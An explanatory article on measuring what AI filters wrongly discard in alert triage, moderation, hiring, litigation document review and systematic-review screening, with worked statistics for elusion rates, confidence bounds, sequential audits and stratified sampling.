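# Auditing what AI filters discard: how to find misses that leave no record

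## How an AI filter hides its own misses

An AI filter splits incoming items into those a person will see and those no person will see. Organisations install one when items arrive faster than staff can read them. Banks filter transactions before investigators look for money laundering, social networks filter posts before moderators judge them, and employers filter job applications before a recruiter opens any. The share of items that matter is perhaps smallest for security teams. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from one security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's computers for intrusions. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about two to thirteen, corresponded to real attacks.

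A filter sorts items into a kept pile, which it passes on for human attention, and a discarded pile, which it closes, rejects or never queues. A false alarm is a kept item that wasn't worth anyone's time. A miss, or false negative, is a discarded item that a careful person with full information would have wanted to see. Staff routinely come across false alarms, but someone has to go looking for misses, because the two kinds of error leave different records.

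### The path of one item

A security alert, for example, arrives as a short record of the time, the machine and the detection rule that fired. A model gives the alert a score that is supposed to rise with the chance that the alert matters, and the filter discards any alert that scores below a threshold. If the score is 0.31 and the threshold is 0.40, the filter closes the alert and no analyst opens it. Some newer filters replace the score with the decision of a language-model agent that searches the logs first, but the alert is still either closed or passed to an analyst.

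Suppose that 100,000 such items arrive in a month and that 500 of them belong in the kept pile. The filter keeps 5,000, including 475 of the 500, and discards 95,000, including the other 25. Every item falls into one of four cells.

| | Filter keeps 5,000 | Filter discards 95,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **500 belong in the kept pile** | 475 correct keeps. A person reads the item, agrees and opens a case. | 25 misses. At most, a log line with a low score. |
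| **99,500 do not** | 4,525 false alarms. A person reads the item, loses a few minutes and marks it as noise. | 94,975 correct discards. At most, a log line with a low score. |

The two cells on the right leave the same record. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) describes the same problem in tools that use language models to search code for security flaws. When such a tool reports no findings, the code may be clean, the model may have misjudged the flawed code, or the flawed code may never have reached the model. Someone reading the tool's report usually cannot tell which.

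Learning theorists call this kind of feedback "apple tasting", because you can find out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. In the version that *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) describes, the learner receives the true label only when it predicts 1. When it predicts 0, its history gets a blank symbol instead. A filter's log of discarded items likewise lacks the true labels.

False alarms also lead people to change the filter, mostly so that it flags less. An analyst who has closed the same useless alert many times adds an exclusion, a clause that stops the detection rule from firing in that circumstance. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran counted such edits across nine years of SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions remain in force after three years. The proposed explanation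 is that people review a rule when it fires, so an exclusion removes the alerts that might have led someone to reconsider it. This conjecture fits the data, but the study did not measure it. It would help explain why exclusions lasted just as long on rules that were the collection's only cover for some attack technique. These are hand-written rules in a shared repository, so the numbers do not carry over to a trained model, but the same pressure to flag less should exist wherever staff tune a filter in response to false alarms.

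### Who could notice a miss

In alert triage, a miss is an attack that the filter closes as benign. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, point out that first-line triage ends in either escalation or closure, and that a closed alert may get no further review. The attacker, who is well placed to notice the error, has no reason to report it. The organisation may learn of the attack later from stolen data or a ransom note, but someone must still trace the damage to one closed alert among many thousands.

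Content moderation involves two filters, each with its own kind of miss. One selects possibly harmful posts for moderators to review, and its miss is a harmful post that never enters their queue and stays online. The other selects acceptable posts for an audience to see, and its miss is a legitimate post that it removes. Outsiders notice some of these misses, because the author of a removed post can appeal and a reader who comes across a harmful post can report it.

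Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, work out what those reactions reveal about a platform's errors. A platform concedes a wrongful removal when it reverses the removal on the original evidence, and concedes that it left a harmful post up when it takes down a reported post under the same policy it applied the first time. After allowing for concessions that didn't admit error, such as goodwill restorations, each count is only a lower bound on the true number of errors of that kind, because many people never appeal and a harmful post may circulate only among readers who like it.

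Surveys can pick up harm that nobody reported. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (2025) compares Facebook's figure for bullying and harassment, 0.08% of content views, with survey results in which 11% of 13-to-15-year-olds said they had been bullied within a seven-day period. Both figures can be right, because the first is a share of views and the second is a share of people. At a rate of 0.08%, a teenager who scrolls past 1,000 items a week would see nearly one violation on average. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the filter missed anything, but it does show that harm can be common even when its rate per view looks small.

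Misses are harder to find in hiring than in either of those cases. A miss in hiring is a suitable applicant whom the filter rejects. The applicant learns of the rejection but cannot tell whether it was a mistake, because they have seen neither the score nor the competing applications. The recruiter never reads the application, and the employer never sees the person work. If the applicant goes on to do the same job very well at another firm, the first firm has no record of it.

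### Measures that register misses and measures that do not

Five measures describe the month in the example:

- **Prevalence**, the share of all incoming items that belong in the kept pile: 500 / 100,000 = 0.5%.
- **Recall**, the share of those items that the filter did keep: 475 / 500 = 95%.
- **Elusion rate**, the share of the discarded pile that consists of misses: 25 / 95,000, or about 0.026%.
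- **Precision**, the share of the kept pile that belongs there: 475 / 5,000 = 9.5%.
- **Accuracy**, the share of all items that the filter put in the right pile: (475 + 94,975) / 100,000 = 95.45%.

A manager reading this list might well focus on the low precision, since more than nine in ten reviews find nothing useful. Suppose the manager raises the threshold until the filter keeps only 250 items, 240 of them correctly. The table compares this stricter filter with the original and with a useless filter that discards everything.

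| | Original | Stricter | Discards everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items kept | 5,000 | 250 | 0 |
| Misses | 25 | 260 | 500 |
| Accuracy | 95.45% | 99.73% | 99.5% |
| Precision | 9.5% | 96% | undefined |
| Recall | 95% | 48% | 0% |
| Elusion rate | 0.026% | 0.26% | 0.5% |

The original filter ranks last by accuracy, behind one that does nothing. Items that should be discarded outnumber those that should be kept by 199 to 1, so accuracy mostly reflects how many of the unwanted items the filter discards. Precision is calculated only from kept items, so misses don't affect it. If the original discarded pile held 475 misses instead of 25, recall would drop to 50%, but every figure computed from the kept pile would stay the same. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this limit in general.

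People have long mistaken high precision for high recall. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, a guide to software that selects documents for lawyers in litigation, discuss an experiment that David Blair and M. E. Maron published in 1985. Lawyers and paralegals searched a collection of documents about a train accident, on 51 topics, and stopped when they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average they had found 20%. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, so the results they could see suggested that the search was going well.

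Current systems show the same gap. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) audited the default moderation system of the social network Bluesky and found a precision of 0.837 and a recall of 0.222. The recall figure is rough because it is based on 1,000 random posts that the researchers judged themselves, and their idea of harm may be wider than Bluesky's. Tsegai and colleagues had more reliable labels because they replayed recorded network activity in which the attacks were already marked. One of the agent designs they tested sent only 8.5% of 1,247 alerts to analysts, and by their counts about 97% of the alerts it sent were real attacks. An analyst who saw only those alerts would have thought highly of the agent, even though it had dismissed 54.2% of the attack alerts.

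The elusion rate, the share of discarded items that are relevant, does reflect misses, but it is easy to misread because it is tiny whenever prevalence is tiny. Grossman and Cormack note that practitioners commonly tout a small elusion rate as proof of a good review, although in a collection where 1% of documents matter, a review that finds none of them has an elusion rate of 1%. Measuring misses as a share of all items creates a similar problem. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate that, at a prevalence of 1%, an audit certifying that misses are at most 0.5% of all items guarantees a recall of only 50%. Converting the rate back into a count makes it easier to interpret. An elusion rate of 0.026% on 95,000 discarded items means 25 misses, which can be compared with the 475 relevant items the filter found.

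### Truth by inspection and truth by outcome

All of this arithmetic assumes that somebody can establish which items the filter should have kept. Sometimes looking at the item is enough. Dvořák, Bím and colleagues (2026), in *DEMUN*, built a filter that searches scanned library pages for music notation, which a person can spot at a glance. The first stage flagged about 100,000 of 4 million pages. Four annotators checked the flagged pages in under two weeks and found notation on 1,507, so the rest were false alarms. Counting the misses the same way would have meant checking the other 3.9 million pages, which could take up to a year and a half at that pace. The team retrained the first stage several times, and each new version missed 1–2% of the 1,507 known pages. They treat this as a lower bound on the miss rate, since a page that every version misses would not be among the 1,507.

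In other settings the truth appears only as a later outcome. Reading an application can't settle whether the applicant would have done the job well. Only months on the job would show that, and the rejection prevents them. Similarly, a bank that refuses a loan never sees whether the applicant would have repaid it. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for situations where the true outcome comes to light only for items that the filter let through. Sampling can reduce the cost of an audit by inspection, but when the truth depends on an outcome, the fact that the auditor wants may not exist yet, or ever.

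A reviewer can judge most security alerts, given enough surrounding evidence. But Tsegai and colleagues found that three of the 225 attack alerts in their test had a log line identical to a harmless one except for the timestamp and process number. A reviewer who saw only those lines could not have told the attack from the harmless event. Other events stay ambiguous until someone checks whether the account's role or an approved maintenance job explains them. Whether inspection works therefore depends on which records the organisation kept.

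### What an audit needs in storage

An auditor can draw items only from a list, called the sampling frame. For each item on the list, the organisation has to store the complete item as it arrived, because nobody can judge a deleted post from its identifier. It also has to store the item's score, along with the threshold and the version of the filter in force when the filter scored the item. An auditor can use the score to see which discarded items came close to the threshold.

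Under Agarwal and colleagues' framework, a second review shows that the first decision was wrong only if the second reviewer had the same evidence, policy version and standard of proof as the first. A review that uses new evidence is a new decision. This matters a lot in security, where an analyst who knows about a break-in discovered in March will find the January alert obvious.

When a filter runs its own searches, those searches are part of the evidence. The test system that Tsegai and colleagues built records every query and its results, and it distinguishes queries that failed from those that ran properly and found nothing. Of the 602 investigations that wrongly dismissed an attack, 211 had ended without retrieving any records, which a log of final verdicts would not have shown.

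Items are hardest to store when an earlier step removed them before the filter scored anything. Suppose a crude rule had thrown out a further 20,000 items before the filter in the example ran, and 50 of them belonged in the kept pile. The filter's recall would still be 95%, but recall for the whole process would be 475 out of 550, about 86%. Grossman and Cormack therefore want a separate random sample from the documents that keyword searches removed before the software ranked the rest. Evron's minimum standard for disclosure is that a report must name each skipped item or give a count of skipped items that a reader can tie to the missing one. A total that is only one lower does not meet this standard, yet that was the only trace one code-scanning tool in the study left in its report when it ignored a file without an extension.

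The items a filter never checks can far exceed those it checks and discards. According to the US Department of Justice, TD Bank deliberately left all domestic automated clearing house payments (electronic transfers between US bank accounts), most cheques and many other transaction types out of its automated monitoring for money laundering. The omitted transactions made up 92% of transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. A random sample of any size from the transactions the system had scored and cleared would have contained none of them.

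## Random samples of the discarded pile and what a clean result proves

Figures computed from the kept pile, such as precision, do not reflect misses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that reading the kept pile more carefully cannot help, because nothing in it puts an upper limit on the number of misses.

The proof compares two versions of the month in the running example. In the first, the filter made no misses. In the second, all 95,000 discarded items are misses. The kept items, their correct labels and every score the filter gave are the same in both versions. An auditor who reads only kept items therefore has the same evidence in both and must report the same upper bound on misses. The bound must be 95,000 to hold in the second version, so the auditor must report 95,000 in the first version too. That is the total number of discarded items, which is known without an audit.

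Nobody seriously believes the second version, but the theorem covers methods that have to be right whatever the discarded pile contains, so an analyst can rule that version out only by assumption. One could assume, for example, that a given score always means the same chance of relevance, and add up those chances over the discarded pile. *SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that counts matching records this way, without collecting new labels for each search. Averaged over all records, the system's probabilities agreed closely with the classifications of the slower model it imitated. For individual searches they were often inaccurate, and the estimated counts were about 15% too high overall. An auditor who doesn't want to rely on such an assumption has to read discarded items.

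### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose an auditor draws n items at random from the discarded pile, and a reviewer who makes no mistakes finds no misses among them. If the elusion rate is p, each draw has a chance of 1 − p of being a correct discard, and the chance that all n are correct discards is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the largest p for which a clean sample would still happen at least 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving gives

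p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 95% confidence, a clean sample of 300 therefore rules out an elusion rate above about 1%, whether the pile holds ten thousand items or ten million. The 95% means that if auditors used this procedure many times, the bound would be too low in at most 5% of audits.

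In the running example, a clean sample of 1,000 gives an upper bound of 0.299% on the miss rate. Across the 95,000 discarded items, that allows up to 284 misses. The filter found 475 relevant items, so its recall could be as low as 475 / (475 + 284), or about 63%. The table shows what other clean samples would establish about the same pile. The first three sample sizes come from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, and the rest is calculated.

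| Elusion rate ruled out | Clean draws needed | Misses still possible among 95,000 | Recall at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | 59 | 4,750 | 9% |
| Above 1% | 299 | 950 | 33% |
| Above 0.5% | 598 | 475 | 50% |
| Above 0.1% | 2,995 | 95 | 83% |

The filter made 25 misses, and each has about a 1% chance of landing in a sample of 1,000, so the sample comes up clean about 77% of the time. A perfect filter would produce a clean sample every time, so a clean result barely distinguishes 25 misses from none. It is more useful for ruling out filters with many more misses. The stricter filter that a manager might have chosen for its precision made 260 misses, and a sample of 1,000 from its discarded pile would come up clean only about 7% of the time.

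When the sample does contain misses, the auditor needs a more general formula. The Clopper–Pearson bound, named after the statisticians who published it in 1934, applies the same reasoning to any count. If the reviewer finds k misses in n draws, the bound is the largest p for which k or fewer misses would still occur at least 5% of the time, where the number of misses in the sample follows the binomial distribution:

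the sum over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) ≥ 0.05.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. If the sample of 1,000 contains one miss, the estimate for the whole pile is 95 misses, but the upper bound rises from 284 to about 450, and the guaranteed recall falls to 51%. With two misses, the bound is about 600 and the guaranteed recall is 44%. Statisticians call the bound exact because it uses binomial probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation. It tends to be cautious, so its real coverage is often above 95%.

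The binomial formula assumes that the auditor returns each item to the pile before drawing the next. In practice auditors don't read the same item twice, so each correct discard they remove slightly raises the share of any misses in the remaining pile. The hypergeometric distribution accounts for this. If a pile of N items contains M misses, a sample of n contains none of them with probability C(N − M, n) / C(N, n), and the upper bound is the largest M that keeps this probability at 5% or more. For the clean sample of 1,000, the bound is 282 misses instead of 284, so the correction hardly matters. It matters more when the auditor reads a large share of the pile.

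A demanding audit requires a large sample. To show that the filter made no more than its actual 25 misses, and so has a recall of at least 95%, the auditor must rule out 26 or more. This takes about 10,300 clean draws by the hypergeometric formula, or about 10,900 by the binomial. Either sample is more than a tenth of the discarded pile and about twice the size of the kept pile, which the organisation installed the filter to keep small.

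Even then the audit would probably fail. With 25 real misses in the pile, a sample of 10,300 contains between two and three on average, and contains none only about 6% of the time. If the reviewer finds three, the upper bound is about 68 misses and the guaranteed recall is about 87%. A filter usually has to be considerably better than the standard to pass, because the audit must allow for chance variation in the sample.

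### The least reading that any audit can get away with

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that even a clever procedure can save only a limited number of labels compared with plain random sampling. Suppose the pile is clean, and an auditor following some procedure reads T items and correctly declares that there are fewer than 26 misses. Now suppose the pile instead contains 26 misses, placed at random. Each item the auditor reads has a 26-in-95,000 chance of being a miss, so the chance of finding any is at most 26T / 95,000. If the auditor finds none, the results are the same as before, and the auditor makes the same declaration, which is now false.

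To keep false declarations below 5%, the auditor must read on average at least 0.95 × 95,000 / 26 discarded items, or about 3,470. This limit applies even if the auditor chooses each item based on the previous ones and also reads the whole kept pile. The simple random sample needs about three times as many items, so another method might need fewer, but the number required always grows in proportion to the size of the pile divided by the number of misses to be ruled out. Sampling more heavily where misses seem likely can help find them, but it doesn't remove this limit when the aim is to show that hardly any exist.

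The sample size needed depends largely on whether the target is a rate or a monthly count. About 300 clean draws are enough to show an elusion rate below 1% at any volume, but an organisation that wants to show fewer than 26 misses a month needs twice as many draws if its traffic doubles.

### From misses to recall

A bound on misses becomes a bound on recall only when the auditor also knows how many relevant items the filter kept. In the running example people read the whole kept pile and found 475. Some kept piles are too large for that, and then the auditor can sample both piles and combine a lower bound on the relevant items kept with an upper bound on the misses:

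recall ≥ (lower bound on relevant items kept) / (lower bound on relevant items kept + upper bound on misses).

In a worked example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a filter keeps 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. The auditor samples 300 discarded sentences and finds no relevant ones, so the discarded pile contains at most 853 misses. A sample of 500 kept sentences contains 100 relevant ones, so the kept pile contains at least 4,983. Each bound allows a 2.5% chance of error, so both hold together with 95% confidence, and recall is then at least 85%. If the discarded sample had contained two misses, the upper bound on misses would have risen to 1,668 and the lower bound on recall would have dropped to about 75%.

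A clean sample of 300 would guarantee a recall of only about 33% in the running example. The two discarded piles are similar in size, but one filter found about 5,000 relevant items and the other found 475, so a similar number of possible misses lowers the second filter's guaranteed recall much more. A filter can therefore have a low elusion rate and still have poor recall.

*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 article by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues on the statistics of litigation software, gives two examples. In the first, a review of a million documents discards 900,000, of which 5% are relevant. This 5% elusion rate amounts to 45,000 missed documents, and recall is only 55%. In the second, reviewers sample 1,500 of 491,500 discarded documents and find 10 misses, an elusion rate of 0.67%. With an estimated 10,000 relevant documents in all, recall is 67%, with a 95% interval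 from 41% to 83%. Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the 10,000 as exact when it was estimated from an earlier sample.

Ahmadia and colleagues also point out that estimating recall to within five percentage points requires a sample with 385 relevant documents, not 385 documents in total, as lawyers often claim. In a collection where 2% of documents are relevant, a random sample would need about 19,000 documents to contain that many.

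### Repairing the filter and auditing it again

An organisation can use the misses an audit finds to improve its filter, but it can't then use the same sample to show that the improvement worked. Suppose the reviewer finds two misses in the sample of 1,000, and engineers add a rule that keeps both. If they run the new filter on the same sample, they will find no misses, and the bound will appear to fall from about 600 to 284. But those two items may be the only misses the rule keeps. The engineers chose the rule because it worked on this sample, so its success there is no evidence about the other 94,000 items.

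Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's bounds all require the organisation to finalise the filter before anyone sees the audit labels. Even learning only that the previous version failed breaks this condition if it influences the next design. The old labels can still guide the repair, but the repaired filter needs a fresh sample from its own discarded pile. Some litigation teams keep a control set, a random sample of documents withheld from training. Ahmadia and colleagues note that teams that look at this set while deciding whether to train further commonly draw a new sample for the final check, for a similar reason.

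Repeating an audit raises the chance of a false pass, even with a fresh sample each time. Suppose a filter makes just enough misses that a sample of 1,000 would contain none 5% of the time. If the organisation draws a new sample after every failure and stops at the first clean one, it has about a 40% chance of a false pass within ten attempts. One remedy is to divide the 5% among a planned number of audits. With ten audits, each is allowed a 0.5% chance of a false pass, and showing that the elusion rate is below 0.5% takes 1,058 clean draws per audit instead of 598. Another remedy is a sequential method such as a confidence sequence, a series of bounds wide enough to hold at every stage at once, which lets the auditor check the results after each label and stop at any time. The auditor has to choose the method before seeing any labels, because the width of the bounds depends on it.

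Comparing several thresholds takes fewer samples if the auditor fixes the order of the tests in advance. Lowering a threshold can only shrink the discarded pile, so the filter with the lowest threshold makes the fewest misses. The auditor tests that filter first, moves to stricter ones one at a time, stops at the first failure and adopts the last filter that passed. Each test can use the full 5% risk of a false pass. The auditor can adopt a filter that misses too much only if the first such filter in the order passes, so the other tests add no risk.

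Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example with three filters that keep 15%, 30% and 38% of a collection. Misses may make up at most 1% of all items, and a sample of 300 from each discarded pile contains no misses. If the auditor divides the 5% error allowance by three, the upper bounds on misses are 1.16%, 0.95% and 0.84% of all items, so the filter that keeps 30% is the smallest that passes. Under the fixed order, the same samples give the 15% filter a bound of 0.84%, so it passes too, and the organisation would have half as much to read. In exchange, the organisation could not change the 1% target after seeing the results.

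### The elusion test in litigation

In American civil litigation, each side must search its own files and hand over the "responsive" documents, meaning those that the other side has requested and is entitled to see. Collections often run to millions of documents, and software now does much of the sorting. In an elusion test, reviewers draw a random sample from the documents that the software set aside and count the responsive ones. The test bounds the elusion rate, which is the share of the set-aside pile that is responsive. When a sample contains no responsive documents, Ahmadia and colleagues recommend the rule of three, by which a sample of 150 shows an elusion rate below about 2% and a sample of 300 shows one below about 1%. Calculating recall, the share of all responsive documents that were found, also requires the number found.

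Language models let lawyers test earlier. A team writes instructions that describe a responsive document, and the model applies them to the whole collection. Because the model needs little training, the team can measure its errors before paying for the full run. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the software company Relativity, propose testing a random sample of about 1,000 documents from the whole collection first, then another sample at the end, since the documents and the instructions may have changed in the meantime. A thousand documents may be too few. If 2% of the collection is responsive, the sample contains about 20 responsive documents, and a model that catches 18 of them could have a recall anywhere from 68% to 99%.

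Relativity's *Prompt Criteria validation statistics*, the manual page for the first of these checks in the company's tool, specifies 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals and treats the human reviewers' decisions as correct. The tool gives a score of −1 to any document it can't process and excludes these documents from both recall and elusion, so an unreadable scan of an important contract adds to a separate error rate but never counts as a miss. Users can also move a slider to choose the cutoff score after the results are in. A Clopper–Pearson interval assumes the cutoff was chosen beforehand, so a team that picks the cutoff with the best figures is using the audit labels for design. The distortion is probably modest because there are so few possible scores, and the second sample can correct it.

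The main objection to the elusion test is that it can miss responsive documents lost elsewhere in the process. In a common workflow, software ranks the documents and people read them from the top until few responsive ones turn up. The usual elusion sample covers only the unread documents, so it can't catch a responsive document that a reviewer read and marked as irrelevant. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a blog article from ACEDS, an association of litigation-technology specialists, works through a hypothetical case with five million documents. Reviewers mark 250,000 as responsive and 750,000 as not responsive, and leave the other four million unread. A sample of the unread documents suggests 80,000 misses and a recall of 76%. Samples from all three groups show another 300,000 responsive documents among those that reviewers had rejected, and the recall falls to 37%.

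The author, Douglas Forrest, chose the numbers himself, and he advises plaintiffs' lawyers, who benefit from stricter tests. But real reviews have produced gaps of similar size. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from a public archive on opioids. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that a language-model tool found 88% of the responsive documents, while a team of 24 people working with ranking software found 64%. According to ACEDS, an elusion sample from the second review's unread pile had contained no misses, so the software reported a recall of 100%. Part of the error was treating a clean sample as 100% recall instead of using it to set an upper bound on misses. But even a careful bound on the unread pile would not have covered the documents that human reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. The discarded pile has to include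 everything that either the software or the reviewers excluded.

Some courts have accepted this objection. Forrest cites two large cases, one over sexual assaults by Uber drivers and one over insulin prices. In both, judges rejected a defendant's plan to rely on an elusion sample alone and also required samples from the rest of the collection.

The opposing party in a lawsuit may still never see the result. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes *Schulte v. LinkedIn* as one of the first rulings on generative AI as the reviewer in civil litigation. LinkedIn used 25 search strings to narrow its documents, then let Relativity's tool decide which of the remaining ones were responsive. People checked samples from each category. According to DLA Piper (2026), the plaintiffs asked the court to bar the search strings or have the tool review every file, and to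 make LinkedIn disclose its elusion estimates and error rates. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused these requests in an order of June 30, 2026 (summarised in Epiq's *AI and the Law*).

*Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (New York Law Journal, 2026) explains that the court treated the request for figures as an inquiry into the search process itself, which requires evidence of a specific deficiency. The court also found that LinkedIn had already met the disclosure order in force. Such evidence is hard to obtain for misses, because the elusion estimate is often what would reveal the deficiency. An elusion estimate for the tool also would not have covered the documents that the search strings removed before the tool ran.

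### When to stop screening studies

Researchers who write systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, face a similar problem. A database search returns thousands of abstracts, software ranks them by likely relevance, and people read from the top. When they stop, the unread abstracts become the discarded pile. *Don't Stop Me Now, 'Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, a comparison of stopping methods, describes stopping after a set number of irrelevant abstracts in a row as common practice.

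Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, replace the fixed run with a hypergeometric test. Reviewers first read in ranked order and then switch to random draws from the unread abstracts. After each draw they suppose that recall is still below the target, say 95%. In that case the unread pile must have held at least a certain number of relevant abstracts when the random draws began, namely

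found so far / 0.95 − found before the random draws + 1, rounded down.

They then calculate the chance of finding so few relevant abstracts if the pile held enough of them to leave the target unmet. When that chance drops below 5%, they stop and can state with 95% confidence that they have reached the target.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen tested the rule on 21 completed reviews in which people had already labelled every abstract, with 100 simulated runs on each. They compared it with a version that treats the abstracts read in ranked order as a random sample, and with two older methods. One older method estimates the total number of relevant abstracts from an initial random sample and stops once 95% of that number have been found. The other stops after 50 irrelevant abstracts in a row.

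| Stopping rule | Runs that missed 95% recall | Reading saved |
|---|---|---|
| Test on random draws | 3.29% | 15% on average |
| Test on ranked abstracts | 0.95% | 17% on average |
| Initial random sample | 39.67% | most often none |
| 50 irrelevant in a row | 39% | 41% on average |

Estimating the total from an initial sample works badly because the estimate is often wrong. With 500 relevant abstracts among 20,000 and a sample of 1,000, reviewers stop too early 48% of the time. In another 29% of cases, the estimate is so high that they never reach their target and read everything. Stopping after 50 irrelevant abstracts saves the most reading, but this rule ignores how many abstracts remain.

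The test takes many draws when relevant studies are rare. One computer science collection had 47 relevant abstracts among 5,999. The ranking worked well, and reviewers had found 45 of them with 5,029 abstracts still unread. To show that they had found 95% of the relevant abstracts, they had to rule out three or more among the 5,029, which takes about 3,200 clean random draws. In a review of proton-beam therapy, they had to rule out 13 or more among 3,369, which would take about 690. The number of draws grows with the ratio of pile size to misses, as in the audit of a security filter, and a better ranking doesn't reduce it much.

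Callaghan and Müller-Hansen acknowledge that they did not formally account for repeating the test after every abstract, which normally increases the risk of a false pass. In their simulations of the random draws, the rate of stopping too early was within 0.2 percentage points of the intended 5%, so the practical effect seems small. The version that uses ranked abstracts has a more basic weakness, even though it scored best. It draws conclusions about the unread pile from the abstracts ranked first, and by the two-versions argument, such evidence proves nothing without an assumption. Here the assumption is that the abstracts people have read are at least as likely to be relevant as the unread ones. That held well across the 21 collections, but it could fail if one group of studies used unfamiliar vocabulary and the software ranked the whole group near the bottom.

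*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) raises a different objection, that a recall target ignores both the cost of reaching it and how much each document contributes. The last two of 47 studies might change a medical conclusion or make no difference to it, and the test treats both cases alike. The paper proposes weighing the cost of further reading against its expected value for the decision the review will inform. That makes sense when someone can quantify the consequences of the decision. A recall target is easier to state in advance and easier for outsiders to check. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* argues that reviewers who stop early should be able to say how confident they are that they have reached their recall target.

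Few reviewers report enough about their screening for anyone to check it. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, a survey of published reviews, found 96 in which software had excluded studies that no person read. In 57 of them, the reviewers did not say how they decided when to stop, and in only seven did they discuss the bias or other limitations this might introduce. This is partly because of the tools they use. *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews* reports that most ready-to-use screening programs still have no built-in stopping rule.

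## Sampling more heavily where misses are likely

In the running example, a random sample of 1,000 discarded items contains 0.26 misses on average, so the auditor usually learns little about what the filter gets wrong. But an auditor usually has some idea where to look. An item that scored 0.39 against a threshold of 0.40 is more likely to be a miss than one that scored 0.02, and banks already test transactions just below their alert thresholds for this reason. An auditor who samples more heavily from the likely items will find more misses, but must then correct for the uneven sampling before drawing conclusions about the whole pile.

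### Strata and weights

The auditor first divides the discarded items into strata, groups that don't overlap and together cover every item. The score is the obvious basis for the division, but the auditor can also use the item's source, such as the detection rule that fired, or the damage a miss would do. The auditor then decides how many items to draw from each stratum and draws them at random. Each item therefore has a known chance of entering the audit sample, called its inclusion probability, which equals the number of draws from its stratum divided by the stratum's size.

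Suppose the 5,000 discards just below the threshold include 15 of the 25 misses, and the other 90,000 include the remaining 10. The auditor labels 700 discards from the first group and 300 from the second, so the inclusion probabilities are 14% and 1 in 300. On average, the sample will contain 15 × 0.14 + 10 / 300, or about 2.1 misses. That is about eight times as many as a simple random sample of the same size would contain.

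Scaling up those finds as if they came from a simple random sample would give about 200 misses, because most of them come from the part of the pile where the auditor read most. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which two statisticians published in 1952, corrects for this by counting each find as one over its inclusion probability:

estimated misses = sum over all finds of 1 / (inclusion probability).

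A miss found near the threshold counts as about 7 misses, and one found in the deep stratum counts as 300. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many samples. A deep miss enters the sample one time in 300 and counts as 300 when it does, so its average contribution is exactly 1. The same reasoning works for any inclusion probabilities above zero. If some items have no chance of entering the sample, the estimate leaves out their misses, and weighting can't correct for that.

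*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this method for measuring the recall of moderation systems under the EU's law on online platforms. It points out that using a poor classifier to form the strata makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it, because a person judges every sampled item.

An unbiased estimate can still mislead in any one month. In about 29 months out of 30, the sample contains no deep miss and the estimate averages 15. In the remaining month, it jumps to more than 300. The long-run average is 25, but a manager who sees only one month's estimate will usually see one that leaves out the deep misses.

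### Finding misses and bounding them

If none of the 1,000 draws finds a miss, the deep stratum, which gets 300 of them, could still contain about 894 misses. A simple random sample of the same size that found no misses would put the upper bound for the whole pile at 284. An upper bound has to hold even if every miss lies where the auditor samples least, so when an audit finds no misses, the bound is roughly three divided by the lowest inclusion probability. That is 3 × 300 = 900 for the targeted sample and 3 × 95 = 285 for the simple one. With a fixed number of draws, raising the sampling rate in one place lowers it elsewhere, so an even rate gives the tightest bound.

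The table compares four ways to allocate 1,000 labels within the same pile. One allocates half to items drawn from the whole pile and half to items drawn from the stratum near the threshold.

| Design | Misses in the sample, on average | Standard deviation of the estimated total | Misses still possible if every draw is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 0.26 | 48 | 284 |
| 224 near, 776 deep | 0.76 | 38 | 347 |
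| 500 from the whole pile, 500 near | 1.6 | 45 | 567 |
| 700 near, 300 deep | 2.1 | 56 | 894 |

The design that puts the most labels near the threshold finds the most misses but gives the worst estimate and the worst bound. An auditor who wants examples for repairing the filter should read mostly items near the threshold, while one who wants to certify that few misses exist should spread the labels evenly. None of the four designs estimates the true total of 25 misses precisely, because every standard deviation is larger than 25.

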